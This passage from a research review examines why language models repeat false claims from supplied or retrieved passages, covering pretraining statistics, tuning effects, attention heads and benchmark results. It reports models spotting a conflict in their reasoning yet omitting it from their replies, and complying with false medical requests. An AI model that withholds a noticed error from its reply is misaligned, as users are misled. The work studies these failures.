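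Comparisons of released models, such as the one by Pandere and colleagues, have the same limitation. They test a model only before and after tuning, so they would miss a peak in between.

The length of training matters for the same reason. Lee and colleagues tested their models only after three passes through the data, but Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on passages can peak before the first pass ends. Lee and colleagues' models may well have followed passages even more closely earlier in training.

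Lee and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in a footnote: the studies reporting a loss used training data without supplied passages. This can't fully explain the loss, because context reliance also fell in models trained only on examples with passages, including SQuAD.

A better explanation is how much the examples require the model to use the passages. Goyal and colleagues could prevent the fall by removing the examples that a model could answer most easily from memory. The responses in the Self-RAG data are often long, and each passage supports a particular sentence, so the passages may have remained useful even when the model knew the general subject. But Lee and colleagues did not sort their examples this way, and they describe the original answers as consistent with what the models already knew. Settling the question would require measuring perplexity without the passages in both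 sets of data and tracking context reliance throughout both training runs.

### SQuAD and a model that knows the answers

Training Llama 2 on SQuAD increased its reliance on context early in the run and reduced it later, although the passages and labels did not change. This suggests that SQuAD does not simply teach models to defer, since more training should then produce more deference.

The effect probably also depends on when the model was built. Almost every SQuAD example was context-critical for QANet, the older model that Kaushik and Lipton tested. Llama 2 probably knew many of the answers already, so it could lower the loss by recalling them instead of using the passage. As models store more facts, the same dataset should do less to teach reliance on passages, unless developers choose material the models cannot know, such as new, private or invented facts.

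Redundant examples strengthen a model's memory whether or not that memory is up to date, so the later fall in reliance on passages is not scepticism. A model that goes back to answering "Kabul" has not judged the report of an earthquake in 2030 to be false. It would be just as likely to disregard a true report of a new capital, and it could still follow a false one if the passage was short, fluent and worded like the question.

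## How much deference is there before any tuning

Before Goyal and colleagues began tuning Llama 2, the model already gave the answer from a false passage to about 40% of their questions about world facts. It had received no instruction tuning, so it had learned this deference from predicting text. Later training can account only for deference beyond what base models already show.

### Why agreement lowers prediction loss

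Suppose a sports club's web page names its treasurer as Ines Moraga and, a few lines later, asks members to send their fees to "Ines". The next word is very likely "Moraga". A model that ignored the earlier lines might give that word a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.21, while one that had learned to copy names from earlier in the page might give it 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. Ordinary documents contain many such cases, and copying lowers the loss in most of them.

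Copying can pay even when the document is wrong, because the loss compares a prediction with the document's next word, whether or not that word is true. Take all the documents that state early on that America fought Taiwan in the First World War and later name the enemy again. Some are alternative histories that keep to Taiwan, while others contain a slip and later give Germany. If a share *r* of them keep to Taiwan, and the model gives "Taiwan" a probability of *q* and "Germany" the rest, its average loss is

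−*r* log *q* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *r*. If *r* is 0.8, a model that relied on its knowledge of history and set *q* to 0.05 would have a loss of 2.41, compared with 0.50 for one that set *q* to 0.8. The best amount of deference for a text predictor is thus the rate at which documents stand by their odd claims.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that next-word training makes models adapt to context in general, especially when each text comes from a single one of several sources. The earlier words then show which source the model is reading. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counts repeated sequences of 10, 15 and 20 tokens in Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, and argues that exact repetition also helps models learn from context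 and keep that ability.

Models also copy irrelevant text from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher probability to any token that had appeared in the prompt, even one chosen at random. False statements had a larger effect than random words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to whole sentences. If a statement that Paris is part of France comes before a question about which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes much more likely to answer with the sentence about Paris and less likely to give the correct sentence about Tokyo. The prompt contains no false claim about Tokyo, so the copying occurs without a knowledge conflict.

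Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether models copy a claim that the prompt denies. They told Pythia models that a country's capital was *not* a certain city, then asked for the capital. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, ranked the named city above the real capital in 97% of cases, about as often as when the prompt asserted the claim (96%). For the largest, with 12 billion weights, the denial lowered the rate from 51% to 9%. Some of the deference in very small models is evidently word copying, which is weak evidence of whether they accept claims.

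### How the balance shifts during pretraining

Kim and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies. The models followed the passage when their training data were consistent, but shifted towards stored knowledge when 1% of the first statements were false. The researchers left the second statement of each fact true, so stored knowledge was the better guide in every conflict during training. This corresponds to an *r* of zero in the formula above, which explains how so few errors could have such a large effect.

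The models still deferred early in training, because they learned to use a passage before they could recall the facts. Copying from the passage gave the right answer about 99% of the time in this data. Once recall became more reliable than copying, the models began to rely more on their stored answers than on the passage.

By the end of training, this shift had left the models able to answer only 31.5% of questions about people they had never seen, even with the answer in the passage. When Kim and colleagues made some people far more common in the data than others, as they are in real text, the models answered 84.0%. These models kept their stored answers about the most common people and deferred to the passage about the rarest. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had earlier reported a similar trade-off in small models. When all the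 categories in the training data were equally common, no model kept both the ability to learn from context and the ability to learn in its weights. The paper proposed a skewed distribution as the remedy.

Kim and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in Pythia, whose developers published copies of the models from many points in pretraining. When a passage conflicted with stored knowledge, models of every size at first preferred the passage and then moved towards stored knowledge, and the larger ones moved further. By the end, Pythia-6.9B gave its stored answer in 86.8% of conflicts and the passage's answer in 5.3%. More pretraining can thus reduce deference on facts that a model has learned well, although the models Uzunoglu and colleagues trained with very long windows of related text did worse on closed-book questions.

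The same dependence on familiarity appears in finished models. Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries into ten groups by how often their names occur in ordinary text. When the supplied text contradicted the true capital, GPT-2 XL still gave the true one in 5.8% of cases for the rarest countries and 54.7% for the most common. The pattern was clear in 17 of 31 models, but not in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those two may have learned even the rarest countries' capitals firmly, or the name counts may not match how often the names occur in their training data.

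In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. Hermann and colleagues did something similar to news articles in 2015, though not to a whole pretraining collection. The models trained on placeholders could recall almost no facts, but they made better use of supplied evidence. With 1.7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of text, the placeholder model scored 53.8% on SQuAD, compared with 47.7% for its twin.

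The experiment shows that pretraining can shift the balance between stored and supplied information. It is weaker evidence about deference, because the researchers fine-tuned every model on each test's own training questions. They also replaced the names in the test passages, so the placeholder models had little knowledge that a passage could contradict.

### The same false fact as a sentence and as a passage

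Pandere and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The questions were about athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capitals. Each false fact came in two forms. The bare form was a single sentence, which the prompt then repeated up to, but not including, the answer. The coherent form supported the claim with invented detail. In one passage, the Russian government's website lists Tokyo as the capital of Russia, and the city also has the royal palace.

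The table gives context reliance before and after tuning.

| Model | Bare sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

When given the bare sentence, the base models deferred at least about two thirds of the time, and tuning sharply reduced this. Replies that gave neither answer account for at most 6 points of Gemma's 50-point drop. When given the coherent passage, the base models deferred almost every time, and tuning hardly changed that.

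This is nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Pandere and colleagues say the tuned models are less likely to accept short, unsupported contradictions, but warn against treating tuning as a defence against well-written misinformation.

It is less clear whether the models responded to the evidence in the longer passages, because the false answer also appears three to five times in these passages, and they end with a question and the start of an answer. Repetition alone can have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it at least 85% of the time, although one had chosen it only 29% of the time after a single statement. In that model, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the single false statement and the question raised the rate from 29% to 93%. The paragraph did not consistently have this effect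 in other model families, and in some models it lowered deference by more than 25 points.

The bare form has its own bias. The prompt repeats the opening words of the false sentence exactly, which makes a text predictor much more likely to repeat the ending too. The base models' rates might well be lower with a differently worded question.

The study has other limits. All six models have 3 to 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chat models. The true and false answers each had to be a single token, which removed every question about authors and company founders, and 61% to 70% of the remaining questions are about sport. Pandere and colleagues selected questions by answer length and did not require a model to know the true answer, so some of the deference may be ordinary reading by a model that had no answer of its own. Leaving out the chat markers kept the comparison with base models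 fair but made the prompts unlike a real conversation.

### Context heads and memory heads

Another way to tell whether tuning created the habit of deference is to look inside the models. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, small components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, examined the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL as it was given the statement that the capital of France is Rome and then answered a question about the capital.

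They blocked one route of information at a time and measured how the answer's probability changed. Information about the question reached the last token first. In later layers, context heads then copied "Rome" from the false statement, and memory heads used the mention of France to recall "Paris". When the model gave the true capital, blocking information from the false one made the true answer more likely, while blocking information from the country's name in the statement made it less likely.

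Jin and colleagues next removed heads of each kind from eight models, including GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2. Without the main context heads, the models gave the stored answer in 93.7% of conflicts on average, up from 49.7%. Without the main memory heads, they gave the supplied answer in 88.8%, up from 50.3%. These were base models, so both kinds of head can develop without instruction tuning.

Pandere and colleagues tested whether tuning replaces these heads. They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the passage's answer and the stored one. They then compared the highest-scoring heads in the base and tuned versions using the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share eight heads, they contain twelve different heads, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share nine,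 it is 9/11, or 0.82.

For the bare sentence, the base and tuned lists shared eight or nine of their ten heads in every family, while two random lists would rarely share more than one. A second way of choosing the heads gave overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82, and only two or three heads per family switched between favouring the passage and favouring memory. The fifty most important connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing heads.

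A head can be active when a model defers without causing it to defer. To test whether the five main context heads cause deference, the researchers replaced their output with its average, which removes the information they carried from the particular prompt. The table shows the resulting change in context reliance for the bare sentence.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −31 points | −10 points |
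| Qwen | −41 points | −12 points |
| Gemma | −83 points | −34 points |

The tuned versions lost fewer points mainly because they started with lower rates of deference. As a share of the starting rate, the untuned Gemma lost about 95% of its deference and the tuned version 92%. The corresponding losses were 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. Suppressing memory heads raised deference by 4 to 25 points, but in Llama, suppressing some random sets of heads raised it at least as much.

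These results are good evidence that tuned models defer to supplied text using components formed during pretraining. They do not show which stage of training set the strength of those components, since later training could have either strengthened or weakened the same attention heads.

### Other models before and after tuning

In other model families, tuning has both raised and lowered context reliance. Fouilhé and colleagues used questions from the same collection as Pandere and colleagues, including questions with longer answers. The table shows the range of context reliance across model sizes in each family.

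| Models | Bare sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, base | 88–94% | 92–95% |
| Pythia, base | 70–86% | 82–94% |
| Qwen3, base | 39–89% | 95–97% |
| Qwen3, tuned | 48–80% | 90–97% |
| Ministral 3, base | 73–79% | 97% |
| Ministral 3, tuned for instructions | 44–67% | 71–76% |
| Ministral 3, tuned for reasoning | 67–81% | 97% |

Every base model deferred to coherent passages at least 82% of the time. Instruction tuning left this deference almost unchanged except in the Ministral models, whose tuned versions deferred at rates more than 20 points lower than their base versions, though still in most cases.

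Tuning raised deference to the bare sentence in some Qwen3 models, from 39% to 71% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found the same exception with a different test. They expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as a plain statement, a rumour or an appeal to authority, and tested each model only on facts it knew. A model counted as following the claim only if it answered yes to a question about the false fact and no to one about the true fact, so always answering yes could not raise its score. In most pairs, the base model followed false claims at least as often as the tuned one, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version.

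Kim and colleagues found a much larger rise. After tuning on the Tulu instruction collection, Pythia-6.9B followed the passage in 77.7% of conflicts, up from 5.3%, and OLMo-7B did so in 71.6%, up from 38.9%. On its own, this result would strongly support the view that instruction data taught models to defer.

But the starting figure for Pythia-6.9B depends heavily on the test. The same base model gave the supplied answer 70% of the time in Fouilhé and colleagues' bare-sentence test. Part of the gap comes from facts the model had never learned, such as who wrote a particular book. But the model also kept the true capital in only about a third of conflicts, and models of its size know most capitals, so missing knowledge cannot explain the whole gap. A base model has no fixed way of treating a question, so the wording of the prompt largely determines what kind of document it continues. Tuning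 may therefore appear to raise deference in one test and lower it in another, even for the same model.

### What pretraining can account for

Deference before tuning is clearest when the supplied passage is fluent. In these tests, base models already deferred to such passages so often that later training could hardly increase the rate. A model would not need training on SQuAD, retrieved documents or grounding scores to repeat a well-written falsehood.

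One objection is that recent base models may have read question-answering text during pretraining. Exam exercises and pages of frequently asked questions are common on the web, and developers can add instruction data to the pretraining mix. The comparison by Pandere and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it starts from finished base models. The high rates for GPT-2 and Pythia weaken the objection. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia's training text from 2020, so both models were trained on text older than Google's FLAN. That text probably included some reading exercises, but they must have been a tiny part of it. The rates overstate these two families' deference somewhat, because the smaller models lacked many of the facts.

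For short, unsupported claims, deference appears to depend much more on later training stages. Tuning lowered deference by 40 to 50 points in the three model families that Pandere and colleagues tested and raised it by more than 30 points in both models that Kim and colleagues tuned. Differences that large suggest the tuning data matter, though the tests differ too much to show which data had which effect.

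Later training also changes whether repeating a false statement is a mistake. If a document says that Messi plays basketball, a base model makes a sensible prediction when it continues with "basketball", but a chat model is wrong to give that answer to someone who wants to know which sport he plays. Developers who turn a text predictor into an assistant therefore need to change this behavior, even if they did not create it.

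Kim and colleagues showed on a small scale that later training can do this. They started with a model that had learned from perfectly consistent biographies and almost always followed the passage. They trained it for 500 more steps on text about 1,000 people, with some of the first statements made false. The model began to keep its stored answers, most often where it was most confident of them. A model that had already learned to resist false statements went back towards deferring when they trained it on clean data.

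## How models behave when the passage is false

Tests of released models measure the combined effect of every stage of training. These tests matter most for models connected to a search engine, because anyone can publish a false web page that the model might retrieve.

Google's AI Overviews, which shows generated summaries with search results, generated advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Robert Hart reported in *Forbes* on 31 May 2024 that Google had restricted the tool after these answers. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) cite this report and another in *MIT Technology Review*, and presume that the search had retrieved erroneous or satirical pages.

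The case is weak evidence about deference, because it does not show what the model would have answered without those pages. A system may also repeat a joke simply because it was built to summarise search results.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked each model a question without a passage and had it write out the background to its answer. They chose a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a royal palace and an official government website as evidence. The researchers dropped a question if the passage failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

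Researchers also made false passages by swapping names, an older method. One of these passages describes London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", although the prompt told it to answer from the passage. The models often kept their own answers after reading swapped passages, but they usually gave the passage's answer after reading coherent ones. On questions about people and places, when two coherent passages contradicted the model's answer, the memorization ratio (how often a model keeps its own answer) was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for ChatGPT.

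Some of the resistance that Longpre and colleagues measured may therefore have come from clumsy editing. In the newer test, by Xie and colleagues, some of the deference was correct, because the test kept questions that the models had answered wrongly. Before filtering, GPT-4 had been wrong on 48.7% of the questions about people and places. One model, for example, named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage named the right one, Otto Preminger.

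The models kept their original answers more often when they were also given a passage supporting those answers. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65.4%, and it reached about 80% for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. ChatGPT's ratio was 43.0%, so the bias was not universal. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its answer came first and 82.8% when it came second, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

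### Subtle and absurd errors

*ClashEval* separates cases where a model should follow a document from cases where it should not. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. For each question, Wu and colleagues took a document that contained the answer and altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. For names, they made a slight change, a larger one and a comical one, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

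The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer when only one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Document wrong, model's own answer right | Document right, model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

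The paper's headline finding, that models abandon correct knowledge over 60% of the time, applies only to the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o did, yet accepted true corrections just as readily. A model can therefore resist falsehoods without rejecting true corrections, at least when many of the falsehoods are far from the truth.

Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. In the steepest case, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer reduced its use of the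 document by 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues used this pattern to correct the models without retraining them. Their method compares the probabilities of a model's answers with and without the document. Because models give higher probabilities to almost any answer when they have a document, the method converts both probabilities to percentiles before choosing the answer with the higher one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

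The test itself contains some errors. One published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for speed skating over 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. A model that rejected this answer would lose a point.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. From 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, they kept the 86 that suited the test and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The tested models then had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences.

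The researchers ran the same test on two older collections, including one by Xie and colleagues. Together, the five models usually chose the false answer on every set of questions except *FaithEval*, whose invented science is easier to recognise as false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini did so about as rarely as the two openly available models. The kind of passage that misled ChatGPT in 2023 still misleads models three years later. It is hard to estimate how much models have improved because the older study included questions that models had answered wrongly.

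Only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In the most common failure, the model gave the false answer without mentioning the conflict. Sometimes, particularly with Gemini and Qwen, the model pointed out the conflict but still chose the false answer.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating a personal blog. Of the two most careful models, GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Across all five models, the rate of flagging a conflict fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, whose errors users are also least likely to notice themselves.

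These rates depend on the models' own ratings of plausibility, not on ratings by doctors or economists. The models also occasionally reported a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer. Either the generated text contained other mistakes or the models reported conflicts that did not exist.

Larger models can follow false passages more often than smaller ones. In *MisleadQA*, the test with matched false and misplaced passages, Qwen3 followed a false passage in 63.7% of cases with 8 billion parameters, 70.9% with 14 billion and 85.4% with 32 billion. The comparison is inexact because each model was tested only on questions it could answer without a passage. The larger models could answer more questions, and may have had low confidence in some of the extra answers.

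The order of passages matters in this test too, but here the first passage has the advantage. When Wang and colleagues supplied a true and a false passage together, six models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time if the true passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. The passages came after the question, so the first one was also the closest to it, and the effect could be due to either its order or its closeness to the question. Either way, a search system that ranks a false page first could do considerable harm even if it also finds the correct page.

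### Documents, users and hospital notes

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families respond to claims from users and from documents. The questions tested common sense and school arithmetic. Each question could follow a claim from a user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong. Since the claims followed the same templates, differences in the models' answers should come from the named source rather than from better writing.

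On average, models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct claim 87% of the time from a user and 90% from a document. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable", meaning they accepted most true corrections but resisted fewer than half of the false ones.

The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from a user raised the odds of a correct answer, did the same for documents, and divided the user figure by the document figure. A ratio below 1 means documents had more influence. After instruction tuning, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3.

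Li and colleagues suggest that later training may favour authoritative sources, which would fit the hypothesis that training taught deference to documents. But the ratio of user influence to document influence can also fall because users influence a model less. On the common-sense questions, the influence of users on the largest Llama 3 model fell from 12.9 to 7.0 with tuning, while that of documents fell from 10.6 to 8.1. In the 8-billion-parameter version, both figures rose.

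Training on a mixture of true and false claims made models more selective about which claims they accepted. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on every combination of sources, always with the correct answer as the label. The model then kept its correct answers against false claims 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted true corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Suppose that either the claim or the model is right in every conflict, and that the claim is right in a share π of conflicts. The original model then answers correctly in 0.92π + 0.18(1 − π) of conflicts, and the tuned model in 0.65π + 0.67(1 − π). The tuned model does better only if π is below about 0.64, so a developer with a reliable collection of documents would lose accuracy by using the tuned model.

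A real hospital record is a much stronger sign of authority than a named document. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the claims came from social media and forum discussions, simulated cases that physicians had checked, and real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in the discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in the social media conversations.

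This could mean that the format of a clinical note makes models more likely to accept a claim, but the notes and the conversations also differ in content. The rest of a discharge note is mostly true, and its false recommendation may be more believable than a typical claim on a forum. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to present the same false claim in both formats.

Two other experiments presented the same claim in different styles, and neither found that an authoritative style generally makes models easier to mislead. Luo and colleagues wrote each false document as a casual post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal scientific article. Most models carried out the task about equally often with all three, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often as the format became more formal. The formal versions also contained more detail, which may have given the model more to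 object to.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, rewrote false facts in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. A relevant false passage lowered the accuracy of three openly available models by 12 to 43 percentage points, but no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third. Neither experiment used hospital notes, so format could still matter for those.

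### Claims that admit doubt

Many passages express uncertainty about their claims. A news report may attribute a claim to a single unnamed witness, and a medical paper may describe a result as preliminary. If a model already has a firm answer, a tentative claim should change that answer less than a confident one would.

*Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?* (Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models adjusted their responses to the certainty expressed in a passage. The models often misinterpreted the stated certainty and relied too heavily on complex passages. They also had trouble recalling stored knowledge after reading an uncertain passage. This last problem is particularly relevant to deference because a model that discounts a doubtful passage still needs its stored knowledge to answer the question.

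The researchers reduced these errors by 25% on average by reminding each model of its earlier answer, adjusting how it interpreted expressions of certainty and simplifying the passage. Most of the errors remained, but these methods don't change the models' weights, so a developer could apply them to an existing product.

A model can also drop the uncertainty from a claim when restating it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models systematically change the degree of certainty when they rewrite scientific and medical text. When models rewrote the same text repeatedly, most of the change in scientific writing came in the first rewrite, while in medical writing it grew with each round. A second model that reads such a rewrite may have no indication that the original was tentative.

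### The wording of the request

The instructions given with a passage also affect how closely a model follows it. Wu and colleagues tested three prompts on GPT-4. In the standard prompt, they told the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question. In the strict prompt, they added "Do not rely on your previous knowledge", and in the loose prompt, they told it to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knows. GPT-4 followed the document less under the loose prompt than under the strict one, and its use of the document fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

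Stricter instructions don't always increase deference. With the ordinary prompt in *MisleadQA*, which doesn't say how to use the passages, the models followed a lone false passage in 75.4% of cases. Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from applicable text, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if the text was missing, inapplicable or contradictory. The share fell to 69.4%, even though following these instructions meant giving the false answer.

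The stricter prompt mainly made models decline to answer more often. When given a true passage and a false one, they declined in 44.5% of cases, up from 1.7%. When they had only a true passage about the wrong year, place or person, the share of wrong answers taken from it fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but the share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Even with a single correct passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. For a user who wants to know the truth, the prompt gives up a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in uncritical deference.

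Telling a model to rely on stored knowledge can help it resist false claims. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge, it kept correct answers against false claims 56.5% of the time instead of 45.3%, and accepted true corrections no less often. The second result is odd because a model that fully followed the instruction would not accept any corrections. When told to rely only on the user, Qwen3-8B kept correct answers against false claims 33.2% of the time.

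Warnings also help, but only partly. Becker and colleagues gave a false passage to some or all of three copies of a model, then had the copies debate a question and vote on the answer. A one-sentence warning that the text might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

General reminders to be objective may have less effect than warnings about a specific error. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how opinions in the prompt changed models' choices on subjects such as renting or buying a home. The opinions raised the probability of the endorsed choice by 8 to 33 percentage points, and a reminder to be objective reduced these effects by only 2 to 6 points. The prompts contained opinions, so the models had no false fact to reject.

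### Obedience or belief?

If a prompt says "answer only from the passage", a model that replies "Taiwan" may be following the instruction, in which case it should still answer "Germany" to a plain question about history. Deference is closer to belief if the model treats the passage's claim as true, and so also uses it when nobody has asked for the passage's version. One answer is not enough to distinguish obedience from belief, but they lead to different patterns across many answers.

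An obedient model should report an absurd claim as readily as a plausible one. Suppose a model treats a share *o* of requests as reading exercises, in which it always gives the passage's answer. In the remaining cases, it accepts a claim of plausibility *x* with probability *b*(*x*). Its context reliance is then

*o* + (1 − *o*) *b*(*x*)

Suppose a model believes a plausible claim 90% of the time and an absurd one 10% of the time. If it also has a 20% chance of following the passage regardless of belief, it will answer from the passage 92% of the time when the claim is plausible and 28% when it is absurd. If a stricter prompt raises that chance to 80%, the rates rise to 98% and 82%. Obedience therefore increases deference overall and makes it depend less on plausibility.

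GPT-4 showed a similar pattern across the three prompts in *ClashEval*, though the factor there was confidence rather than plausibility. Under the strict prompt, it followed documents more often, and its own confidence made less difference. The standard prompt does not forbid outside knowledge and left models free to reject many of the more extreme errors, so their deference under it was not purely obedience. *MisleadQA* supports this conclusion because its models usually gave the false answer without being told to rely on the passage. But a model may infer from the format alone that it is taking a reading test, especially after training on datasets such as SQuAD.

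Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of obedience. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justifications they gave the user. When a model mentioned the conflict only in its reasoning, it had noticed the problem and left it out of its reply. But a model's reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged conflicts more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

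*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models complied with plainly illogical requests for false medical information even though they had the knowledge to recognise the error. The study tested user requests rather than claims in passages, but it shows that a model can produce a false statement while retaining the correct fact.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, studied models from four families and found a single direction in their internal states that shifts answers towards either the passage or stored knowledge. They derived the direction from simple factual conflicts, but pushing a model along it also improved its use of retrieved documents and its ability to follow rules stated in the prompt. This suggests a general tendency to use whatever the prompt supplies, which is closer to obedience than to accepting a particular claim. The experiment shows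 that this direction can change a model's choice, but something else may normally determine it.

Obedience to a test format is a less convincing explanation when the request is for real work, because someone who wants a health leaflet presumably wants it to be accurate, even if the attached document contains an error. Yet in Luo and colleagues' realistic tasks, the models flagged conflicts about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to do the task as given when the stakes were higher.

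A third possibility is that a model fails to use what it knows, rather than obeying or believing the passage. Wang and colleagues asked models in a separate request whether a true passage about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question. Even when a model correctly said that it did not, it chose the passage's answer 20.3% of the time when answering the question. Shayegh and colleagues found that models had difficulty recalling knowledge after an uncertain passage, which also suggests this kind of failure. If such failures are common, reminding a model of its own earlier answer should help more than telling it to be sceptical. Their method included such a reminder but combined it with two other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

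Asking a model whether it believes a document may not show whether it does. Luo and colleagues describe cases in which a model rated a false document as fully plausible, then objected to it when a task required using it.

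## Training and scoring that reward flagging an implausible passage

In the tests by Luo and colleagues, some models identified a claim as false in their reasoning but didn't mention this in their reply. Training can discourage this omission only if the scoring rewards replies that flag the passage as probably wrong. Exact match, most grounding scores and the labels in Context-DPO do not reward such replies.

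### When a flag pays

Let *q* be the chance that the passage's answer is right. Suppose that repeating this answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses *w* points if it is wrong. A flag earns *g* points if the passage is wrong and loses *h* points if it is right, because needless objections waste the user's time. On average, repeating the passage is worth

q − w(1 − q)

and flagging it is worth

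g(1 − q) − hq

Flagging is worth more when (g + w)(1 − q) is greater than (1 + h)q, which means

q < (g + w) / (1 + g + h + w)

If *w* and *h* are both 1 and *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43.

| Chance that the passage is right | Value of repeating it | Value of flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.80 | −0.85 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | +0.35 |

In an earlier example, a report of a country's new president deserved 90% confidence and a report of an American war with Taiwan deserved 0.2%. Under this scoring, a model should repeat the news about the president and flag the claim about Taiwan. The threshold also depends on the penalties for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as it might for a question about a drug dose, the model should flag any passage in which its confidence is below about 83%. If a needless flag loses 4 points and a wrong answer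 only 1, the threshold drops to 23%.

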